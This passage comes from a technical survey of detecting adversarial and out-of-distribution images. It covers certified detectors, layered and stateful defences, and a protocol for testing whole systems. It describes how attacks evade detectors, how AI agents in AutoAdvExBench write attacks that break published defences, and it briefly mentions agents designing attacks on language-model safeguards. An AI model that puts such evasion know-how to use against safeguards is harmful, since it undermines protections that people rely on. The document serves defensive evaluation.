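The search covers too many images to be practical. With changes of up to 4 in either direction, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine options, which makes about 10^2,931 possible images. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier, and it doesn't show that robust detection is impossible.

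Tramèr also proved the converse: one can turn a classifier that withstands attacks up to ε/2 into a detector for attacks up to ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepted an altered image with the wrong label, every image within ε/2 of it would have the same wrong label, including the one halfway back to the original. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen. This construction also needs an infeasible search, and it may reject ordinary images close to a class boundary.

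### Checking published claims

Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows five detectors from earlier sections. The third column is a lower bound on the share of images on which each system would withstand attacks if its reported results were correct.

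| Detector | Budget | Implied by the results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 20 per pixel value | 81% | 59% |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean size 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean size 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | Euclidean size 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 per pixel value | 66% | 79% |

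Some detector designers had tested only fixed attacks and reported how many their detectors caught. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, a stronger claim than some of the designers made.

One of the 14 detectors had reportedly performed well on handwritten digits when attackers could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9. That limit is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one real digit with another. No detector could catch that substitution, so the reported results must have come from a weak attack.

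Passing the check is not evidence of robustness. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed even though an attack designed for it had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

An implausible result doesn't strictly prove an error either, because the implied classifier may take unlimited time to run. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would still be a breakthrough, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. That argument rests on experience with current methods and is not part of the proof.

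### Why the theorem does not cover OOD inputs

The theorem concerns images that have a correct label among the classes. A system could meet the theorem's condition for every road sign and still accept every mailbox as a stop sign, because a mailbox has no such label. Tramèr does not extend the result to OOD inputs, and the guarantees described below for those inputs use other methods.

The proof would carry over if OOD images counted as an extra "background" class and the system had a separate response for suspected tampering. The system would have to classify unaltered OOD images as background, and either classify altered ones as background or report tampering. It would also have to avoid classifying altered ordinary images as background. The search would then recover "background" for an altered mailbox, just as it recovers "stop" for an altered stop sign. But the result would apply only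 to the collection of OOD images used to define the class.

Robust OOD detection may not need such a theorem. Karunanayake and colleagues define the task as accepting every slightly altered ordinary image and rejecting every slightly altered OOD image. This is already a form of robust classification with two classes, because rejecting an image is correct only if the image is OOD.

### How interval bounds limit confidence

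An attack that finds an altered image receiving high confidence shows only that the highest possible confidence is at least that high. A certificate proves an upper limit on the confidence that any permitted alteration of an image can receive. If that limit is below the detector's threshold, the detector will reject every such alteration.

Interval bounds are a simple way to compute the limit. The calculation replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. It finds a unit's largest possible output by using the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for those with negative weights.

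Suppose an outlier has two pixel values, 0.50 and 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier with two classes computes the lead of the first logit over the second as

lead = 10 · (first value) − 20 · (second value)

For the unaltered outlier, the lead is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. With ε = 0.01, the first value can rise to 0.51 and the second can fall to 0.19, so the lead is at most 5.1 − 3.8 = 1.3 and the confidence is at most 0.79. A detector that accepts only inputs with confidence above 0.80 will therefore reject every version of this outlier altered within that limit.

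In a deep network, the bounds can be much too loose because they treat each range as independent. For example, if two units both copy a pixel value that ranges from 0.49 to 0.51, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation allows a difference of up to 0.02. This excess can build up over many layers, so designers use fairly shallow networks and train them to keep the bounds tight.

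### GOOD and ProoD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used interval bounds to train a classifier called GOOD. For each pair of classes k and l, they compute a limit dₖₗ on how far logit k can exceed logit l. The confidence anywhere within the budget is then at most

max over k of 1 / Σₗ exp(−dₖₗ)

Training lowers these limits for a large collection of outliers while teaching the classifier to label ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, some outliers resembled the ordinary classes, and enforcing low limits on all outliers made the classifier less sure about ordinary images. The best balance came from enforcing the limits only on the 80% of outliers in each batch that already had the lowest limits.

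ProoD, by Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoids forcing the whole classifier through interval bounds. A small separate network estimates the probability q that an image is in-distribution, and only this network needs a certificate. With K classes, the final probability of class y is

p(y) = q · c(y) + (1 − q) / K

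where c(y) is the probability from an ordinary classifier. If q is close to 0, every class gets about 1/K, however confident the ordinary classifier is. With ten classes, if q can't exceed 0.30 anywhere within the budget, the final confidence can't exceed 0.30 + 0.70 / 10 = 0.37.

The table shows the main results. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated as if every outlier reached its confidence limit, so no attack within the budget can push it lower. Budgets are on a 0 to 1 scale, where 0.01 is about 2.6 out of 255.

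| Method | Ordinary data | Accuracy | OOD images | ε | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| GOOD | House numbers | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| GOOD | Handwritten digits | 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
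| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | House numbers | 0.01 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.766 | 0.173 |

ProoD and an ordinary classifier both reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProoD's proven limits were also tight. On CIFAR-100 images, the strongest attacks lowered its AUROC to 0.468, and the proven minimum was 0.461, so the true worst case lies between the two.

The guarantees on CIFAR-10 are modest. A useless detector that gave every image the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5 under the usual rule for ties, and no attack could change that. ProoD is distinctive because it combines its guarantee with good detection of unaltered images. Outlier Exposure detects unaltered images about as well, but attacks reduced its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 0.007.

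ProoD guarantees almost nothing at a working threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Meinke and colleagues could guarantee only that the miss rate would not exceed 99.9% for CIFAR-100 images and 100% for house numbers. Their attacks reached miss rates of 99.7% and 100%. The guaranteed AUROC of 0.461 doesn't show this, because an altered outlier can pass the threshold and still get a lower confidence than many ordinary images.

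A lower guaranteed miss rate would also limit the joint success rate, because the confidence limit applies to every class. If that limit is below the threshold, the attacker can't get the image accepted under any label.

ProoD's certificate does not cover altered ordinary images. Meinke and colleagues also attached ProoD's certified network to an adversarially trained classifier, which kept its 87.35% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and its 58.5% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255. This combination resists both relabelling and OOD evasion, but only its resistance to OOD evasion is proven.

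### Certificates based on distance

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) shows how to certify existing OOD detectors without special training. The method averages a classifier's probabilities over many copies of an image, each with added random noise of standard deviation σ. Changing the image by a Euclidean distance r can then raise the averaged confidence by at most about 0.80 · r / σ. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.05, a confidence of 0.60 can rise to at most 0.76.

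This budget is hard to compare with those of GOOD and ProoD. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 produces a change with a Euclidean size of about 0.55. With the same noise, the formula would allow the confidence to rise by about 1.8, which is no limit because confidence cannot exceed 1. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged classifier, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty because a computer can average only a finite number of copies.

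*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer certificate for detecting adversarial examples, based on the margin, which is the top class's lead over the next. If an attack changes the label, the margin must be zero somewhere between the original image and the altered one. For example, if the margin can change by at most 4 per unit of distance and the attack can move the image by at most 0.5, the altered image has a margin of at most 2. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of 2 or less therefore catches every successful attack within that distance.

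The maximum rate of change, known as the Lipschitz constant, is difficult to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes little computation but typically gives a far too high figure, and therefore a very small certificate. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the rate near each image, so the proof holds only where the estimate is high enough. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them.

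With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one version of the detector falsely rejected 93.6% of ordinary images on a VGG16 network. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this false-alarm rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1, the false-alarm rate was 3.6%.

The proof also assumes that the attacker starts from an image the classifier labels correctly. An unaltered OOD image may have a large margin in some class, and this detector would then accept it.

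### What a local guarantee leaves out

In the example with two pixel values, the certificate for ε = 0.01 proved that the outlier's confidence would stay below 0.79. If the attacker can change each value by 0.03, the values can become 0.53 and 0.17. The lead is then 1.9 and the confidence 0.87, so the detector accepts the image. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only changes of up to 0.01 per value.

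Another outlier, with values of 0.60 and 0.20, has a lead of 2 and a confidence of 0.88 without any alteration. A certificate for the original outlier doesn't apply to this one. The defender can compute a limit for any new image, but the limit isn't guaranteed to be below the threshold.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recomputed GOOD's limits at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the guaranteed AUROC fell from 0.423 at ε = 0.01 to 0.326 at ε = 0.03. Some protection therefore extended beyond the training budget, but establishing this took a new calculation. Both methods also gave non-zero guarantees on collections of outliers left out of training. These results apply to the images tested and can vary widely, as with the 0.033 for handwritten letters.

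A guarantee may also cover the wrong kind of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector with a certificate that limits false alarms. The attack moves the features of each outlier towards those of the nearest ordinary example. Moving them three-quarters of the way reduced the share of outliers detected from 61.5% to 0.4%. The certificate remained valid throughout, and the average false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%.

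## What the findings mean for layered defences

When detectors are layered, the second adds protection by catching images that the first misses. Measuring each detector's miss rate separately doesn't show how many of those images the second would catch.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacked images. If their failures are independent, meaning that fooling one detector doesn't change an image's chance of fooling the other, the rates can be multiplied, and 1% of attacked images pass both. If exactly the same images fool both detectors, 10% get through. The table shows the possible range for this example and two others.

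| Outcome for a single set of images | Smallest possible share | If independent | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images that pass both, if 10% pass each | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Attacked images that pass both, if 97% pass one and 90% pass the other | 87% | 87.3% | 90% |
| Ordinary images that the system rejects, if each detector rejects 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 10% |

In the middle row, one detector stops 3% of the images and the other stops 10%, so together they stop at most 13%. Testing each detector separately on the same images can therefore prove that a stack is weak, but it is much less useful for proving that a stack is strong, because two low miss rates don't show how many images both detectors miss.

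Rates measured on different images can't be combined, so the 2019 Princeton figures for ODIN and MagNet don't set a lower limit on the share of images that would pass both.

For two detectors with the same miss rate m, the share of attacked images that passes both is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they coincide. With m = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, 5.5% pass both. But both m and ρ depend on the attack. An attacker who knows about both detectors searches for images that pass both, so a correlation measured on simpler attacks is a poor guide to what that attacker can achieve.

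Even a true joint miss rate of 1% may not be low enough if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A second detector also adds false alarms. If the two detectors' false alarms are independent, each detector would have to run at a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% to keep the total near 5%, and lowering the rate makes a detector miss more attacks. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's separately trained verifier caught 39% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 22% at 1%. A fair comparison is therefore between the stack and a single detector with the same total false-alarm rate.

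### Why layers fail together

Detectors that rely on similar features tend to miss the same images. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured how well attacks transfer between eleven vision models for driving, some of which draw boxes around objects while others trace their outlines. The attacks used 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with ε = 16.

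One attack targeted a box-drawing model with a ResNet-50 backbone and cut its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 30.2 to 0.18. The same images cut the score of an outline-tracing model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. An outline-tracing model with a transformer backbone fell only from 21.0 to 9.4, so the type of backbone mattered more than the task. Post-hoc detectors share even more with the classifier, because they use its own features or logits.

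How much a second detector helps also depends on how its gradient relates to the first detector's. If a small step that lowers one suspicion score also lowers the other, the second detector adds almost no difficulty for the attacker. If the two gradients are at right angles, the attacker can lower either score without raising the other. A detector hinders the attack mainly when lowering its score conflicts with another of the attacker's goals, as it did for one signal in the layer-inconsistency detector of Yun and colleagues.

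Many OOD detectors also treat a large logit for one class as a sign that an image is in-distribution. This helps explain why the images built to pass TriScore also passed other detectors, even though Gursoy and Mansard had not optimised the images against those detectors.

A detector that measures more things can still be a single layer of defence. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) presents a detector for adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. Some earlier detectors count how many units in a network layer are active above a fixed threshold, so an attacker can design a patch that looks ordinary at that threshold. SpaNN applies many thresholds and examines how the pattern of active units changes from one to the next. That change would be harder to imitate, but SpaNN still produces a single score that an informed attacker can target.

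### A robust classifier behind the detector

In their 2024 survey, Karunanayake and colleagues proposed a unified filter that puts an OOD detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier. An attack could then fail because the detector rejects the image or because the classifier keeps its original answer. The detector could also discard clear OOD inputs and pass doubtful ones to an adversarial-example detector.

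The proposal is a direction for research, with no experiments to support it. Many attacks stop at the smallest change that alters the label, which leaves the classifier unsure, so even a simple confidence or energy detector is likely to catch them. But the proposal comes with a warning that an attacker can keep changing the image until the classifier is highly confident. Karunanayake and colleagues expected more sophisticated detectors such as ReAct to be harder to evade, but the imitation attack of Kaya and colleagues had already defeated ReAct.

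When Song and colleagues tested a similar combination in 2020, the robust classifier protected the label but weakened the OOD detector. Using a separate network for the OOD detector, as ProoD does, could avoid this trade-off.

The survey also favours using one technique to detect both kinds of input where possible. A single technique would need less computation and maintenance, and as a general principle of security design, simple mechanisms are easiest to secure. However, a single score is easier to attack than two separate thresholds.

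### A separately trained model

A model with its own features is a better candidate for a second layer. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare the output of a model that draws boxes around objects with that of a model that traces their outlines. An object counts as consistent if both models find it in the same place and give it the same label. They score agreement as the harmonic mean of the two models' shares of consistent objects. If one model finds 10 objects, the other finds 8, and 6 match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. If an attack makes the first model report 40 objects, of which only 2 match the other model's 8, the score drops to 0.08.

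All 30 pairs of models had an AUROC above 0.85, and most exceeded 0.95. Pairs with similar backbones did well even though attacks transferred between them, because the attacks caused different errors in each model. An attack that fools both models can therefore still be detected if their outputs disagree.

In these tests, each attack targeted only one of the two models. An informed attacker would add the other model to the loss and try to make both detect the same false object. Two image classifiers are also less likely to disagree than two models that detect dozens of objects, since each classifier outputs only one label and the attacker can push both towards the same class.

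Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier faced attacks on both of its models at once. The results suggest that a second model trained against informed attackers can stop a substantial share of attacks, though far from all.

### Limits on queries and records of past queries

A query-only attacker has to learn about the system by submitting images. The Princeton attack on Clarifai's model needed about 3,000 on average. With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, that attack would take 30 accounts one day, or one account about a month. Attackers need even more queries if the system returns only labels, without probabilities. Two label-based attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, typically need 20,000 to 35,000 queries even without a defence.

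Stateful detection uses the similarity between these queries. It stores a compact record of past queries and looks for sequences that resemble a search. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, do this in two phases:

1. The system rounds pixel values coarsely, using a secret random offset, and compares random sections of each image with earlier queries. If enough sections match, it adds the image to a suspicious sequence.
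2. It then tests whether the classifier's probability for one class depends on the earlier values in the sequence. That happens in an attack, because each query builds on the results of previous ones. Similar images from a security camera don't usually show the pattern.

The second phase greatly reduced false alarms. On each of two datasets, the full system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones. Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity, flagged 96% to 100% of sequences of ordinary camera images.

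Lee, Fang and Chang then tested the first phase against an adaptive attack called OARS, which probes the detector to find out how much random noise will make queries look unrelated, then adds that noise during the attack. Combined with HopSkipJump or Boundary Attack, OARS had a 0% success rate against this phase on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Against Blacklight, it succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images but failed on CIFAR-10.

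According to the paper's discussion, OARS produced adversarial examples, but only with substantial noise. The examples were presumably too visibly altered to count as successes. The noise OARS selected was roughly twice as strong as the noise it used against Blacklight.

The 0% figure is based on only 20 images per dataset. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail on all 20 about one time in twenty. The limit of 50,000 queries may also have kept the success rate low, because successful Boundary Attacks on Blacklight took about 41,000 on average. To save memory, the system drops suspicious sequences that have not grown recently, so a patient attacker might avoid detection by spreading queries out over time.

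Stateful detection can also only catch attacks that are built by repeatedly querying the system. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier, or who trains a substitute model, can build adversarial images offline and submit only the finished images. Detectors that track each account separately are also weak against attackers who divide their queries among several accounts.

### Checks from other sensors

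Extra sensors don't automatically protect a system, even though a small change to a camera image doesn't change what a radar or laser scanner measures. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found this in a driving simulator by attacking only the cameras of two automated driving systems. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and a third made small digital changes that create "ghost" objects.

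The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6. Continuous blurring reduced one system's score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring about two frames a second reduced the scores to 36 and 70.

The system that did better under blurring had a safety controller that restricts dangerous actions. The controller also made the system stop unnecessarily, as a false alarm would, and even without an attack the system ran out of time after 74% of the route.

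All these results come from a single route of 1,130 metres, and some are erratic. For example, the slower system scored a perfect 100 under several interference attacks, which was higher than its score without an attack. The study is good evidence that camera attacks can cause severe failures despite intact sensors, but the individual scores do not reliably measure how severe each attack is.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector on images from three cameras with overlapping views. It checks whether the views are consistent with each other and with the previous frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including which of the three attacks had produced each attacked image. An OOD method trained without examples of the attacks recognised the images attacked by blurring but could not separate the other two kinds of attacked image from ordinary ones.

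The perfect score applies only to attacks that the detector had seen in training, from attackers who did not know about the detector. The detector compares cameras with each other, so the results don't show whether a radar or laser scanner could expose an attack on all the cameras. Sahu and colleagues left the response to an alarm for future work, so it is unknown whether detection would have prevented the crashes. If the response is to stop the car, an attacker could stop it by triggering false alarms.

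### Human review

Small pixel changes that fool a network rarely fool a person, so a reviewer who sees the altered mailbox will still recognise it as a mailbox. But in most designs, reviewers see only the images that the detectors reject, so they don't see successful attacks, which the detectors accept. Sending reviewers a random 1% of accepted images would expose, on average, one in a hundred successful attacks.

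False alarms limit how much review is possible. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, including 1,000 attacked ones, and its two detectors have a combined false-alarm rate of 9.75%. The detectors would wrongly flag about 97,400 ordinary images for review. Even if they caught every attack, only about 1% of the images under review would be attacks. An attacker could make this worse by causing false alarms on purpose, as in the attack on Clarifai's model.

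Human review is most useful when decisions can wait and mistakes would be serious, such as when checking identity documents. It is too slow to decide whether a moving car should brake.

### Do detectors that informed attackers can pass have any value?

Supporters of detectors argue that most real attackers are not fully informed. Sahu and colleagues suggest that detector-aware attacks may be impractical against real-time systems, because they need a lot of computation and access that an attacker may not have. Sound waves or electromagnetic interference would also have to be extremely precise to fool both the driving system and the detector despite background noise. This argument is convincing for physical interference but weaker for the ghost-object attack, which changes the digital image directly.

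TriScore shows that attacks succeed far more often when the attacker targets the detector. On the Swin-T network, the success rate was 16% when the attacker ignored the detector and 99% when the attacker targeted it. At these rates, about 25% of all attacks would succeed if 90% of them ignored the detector and the rest targeted it, and about 58% would succeed if the split were even.

Critics reply that a system's security depends on the best available attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, call robustness against the strongest attack the only metric that matters for security. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The share of careless attackers can also fall, because once someone publishes code for a detector-aware attack, people who could not have designed it can run it.

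A detector that stops only careless attackers can reduce the number of successful attacks and incidents to investigate, which may justify its false alarms. But it should not count as evidence that the system can withstand a determined attacker.

Designers of new detectors increasingly accept the stricter standard, as Zhou and colleagues did in testing their set-level detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, includes four attacks aimed jointly at the classifier and detector, and uses the same images and random starting points for every method so that luck doesn't favour one. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that match images with text, assumes the attacker knows its scoring method but not the particular batch of ordinary images used for comparison. Each of these tests pairs a classifier with only one detector, so they don't measure how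 well a stack of detectors would do.

### Attacks written by AI agents

The argument that detectors make attacks harder depends on attack design requiring expertise that few people have. Tramèr and colleagues had to adapt their attacks to each defence by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can do this work. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples against it. The defences include detectors, robust classifiers and methods that clean the image.

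The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. Agents didn't do significantly better when given a published attack on the same defence, which suggests that they struggled more with implementing an attack than with devising one. In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

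In 2025, AI agents could already write attacks tailored to a defence, though they failed on most research code. These percentages combine all types of defence, and some implementations may differ from the best version of the method. They also come from models that are now well behind the best available, so today's agents can do at least this well. In the related field of language-model safeguards, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

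The attacks also take little compute to run, with the attack on TriScore using only 40 gradient steps per image. If an agent can write the code, defenders can no longer rely on the difficulty of designing a detector-aware attack to deter most attackers. Defenders can use the same agents to test a system before releasing it.

### Testing the whole system

A test of a layered defence should attack the system in the form in which it will run:

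1. Set all thresholds on ordinary images, then measure the false-alarm rate of the complete system on a separate set of ordinary images.
2. Build each attacked image against the classifier and all detectors together. Count a success only if that same image passes every detector and receives the attacker's chosen label.
3. Try a wide range of weights for each detector, including zero, until success falls on both sides of the best setting. Add more steps, random restarts and attacks that alternate between goals.
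4. Start from ordinary images and from several sources of OOD images, including the ones that the system handles worst.
5. Report the joint success rate next to the false-alarm rate and the miss rate on unaltered OOD images.

Testers should also attack individual parts of the system, since attacking one part can do more damage than attacking the whole, as happened with ROSS. For attacks that start from ordinary images, they can also apply Tramèr's plausibility check to the whole system.

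Tests on OOD images should also include much larger changes because, as Karunanayake and colleagues point out, an attacker who starts from an unrelated picture often has no reason to keep it recognisable.

Suppose 1,000 altered logos go through a system with a combined false-alarm rate of 8%. The OOD detector accepts 620 and the adversarial-example detector accepts 540, but only 480 pass both. Of those, 430 receive the attacker's chosen label, so the joint success rate is 43%. To measure the adversarial-example detector's contribution, the tester should remove it, reset the OOD detector's threshold to give 8% false alarms, and run a new attack. The old images won't do, because the attacker can now use all of the permitted change to fool the classifier and the OOD detector. If 45% of the new images succeed, the adversarial-example detector was adding very little protection.
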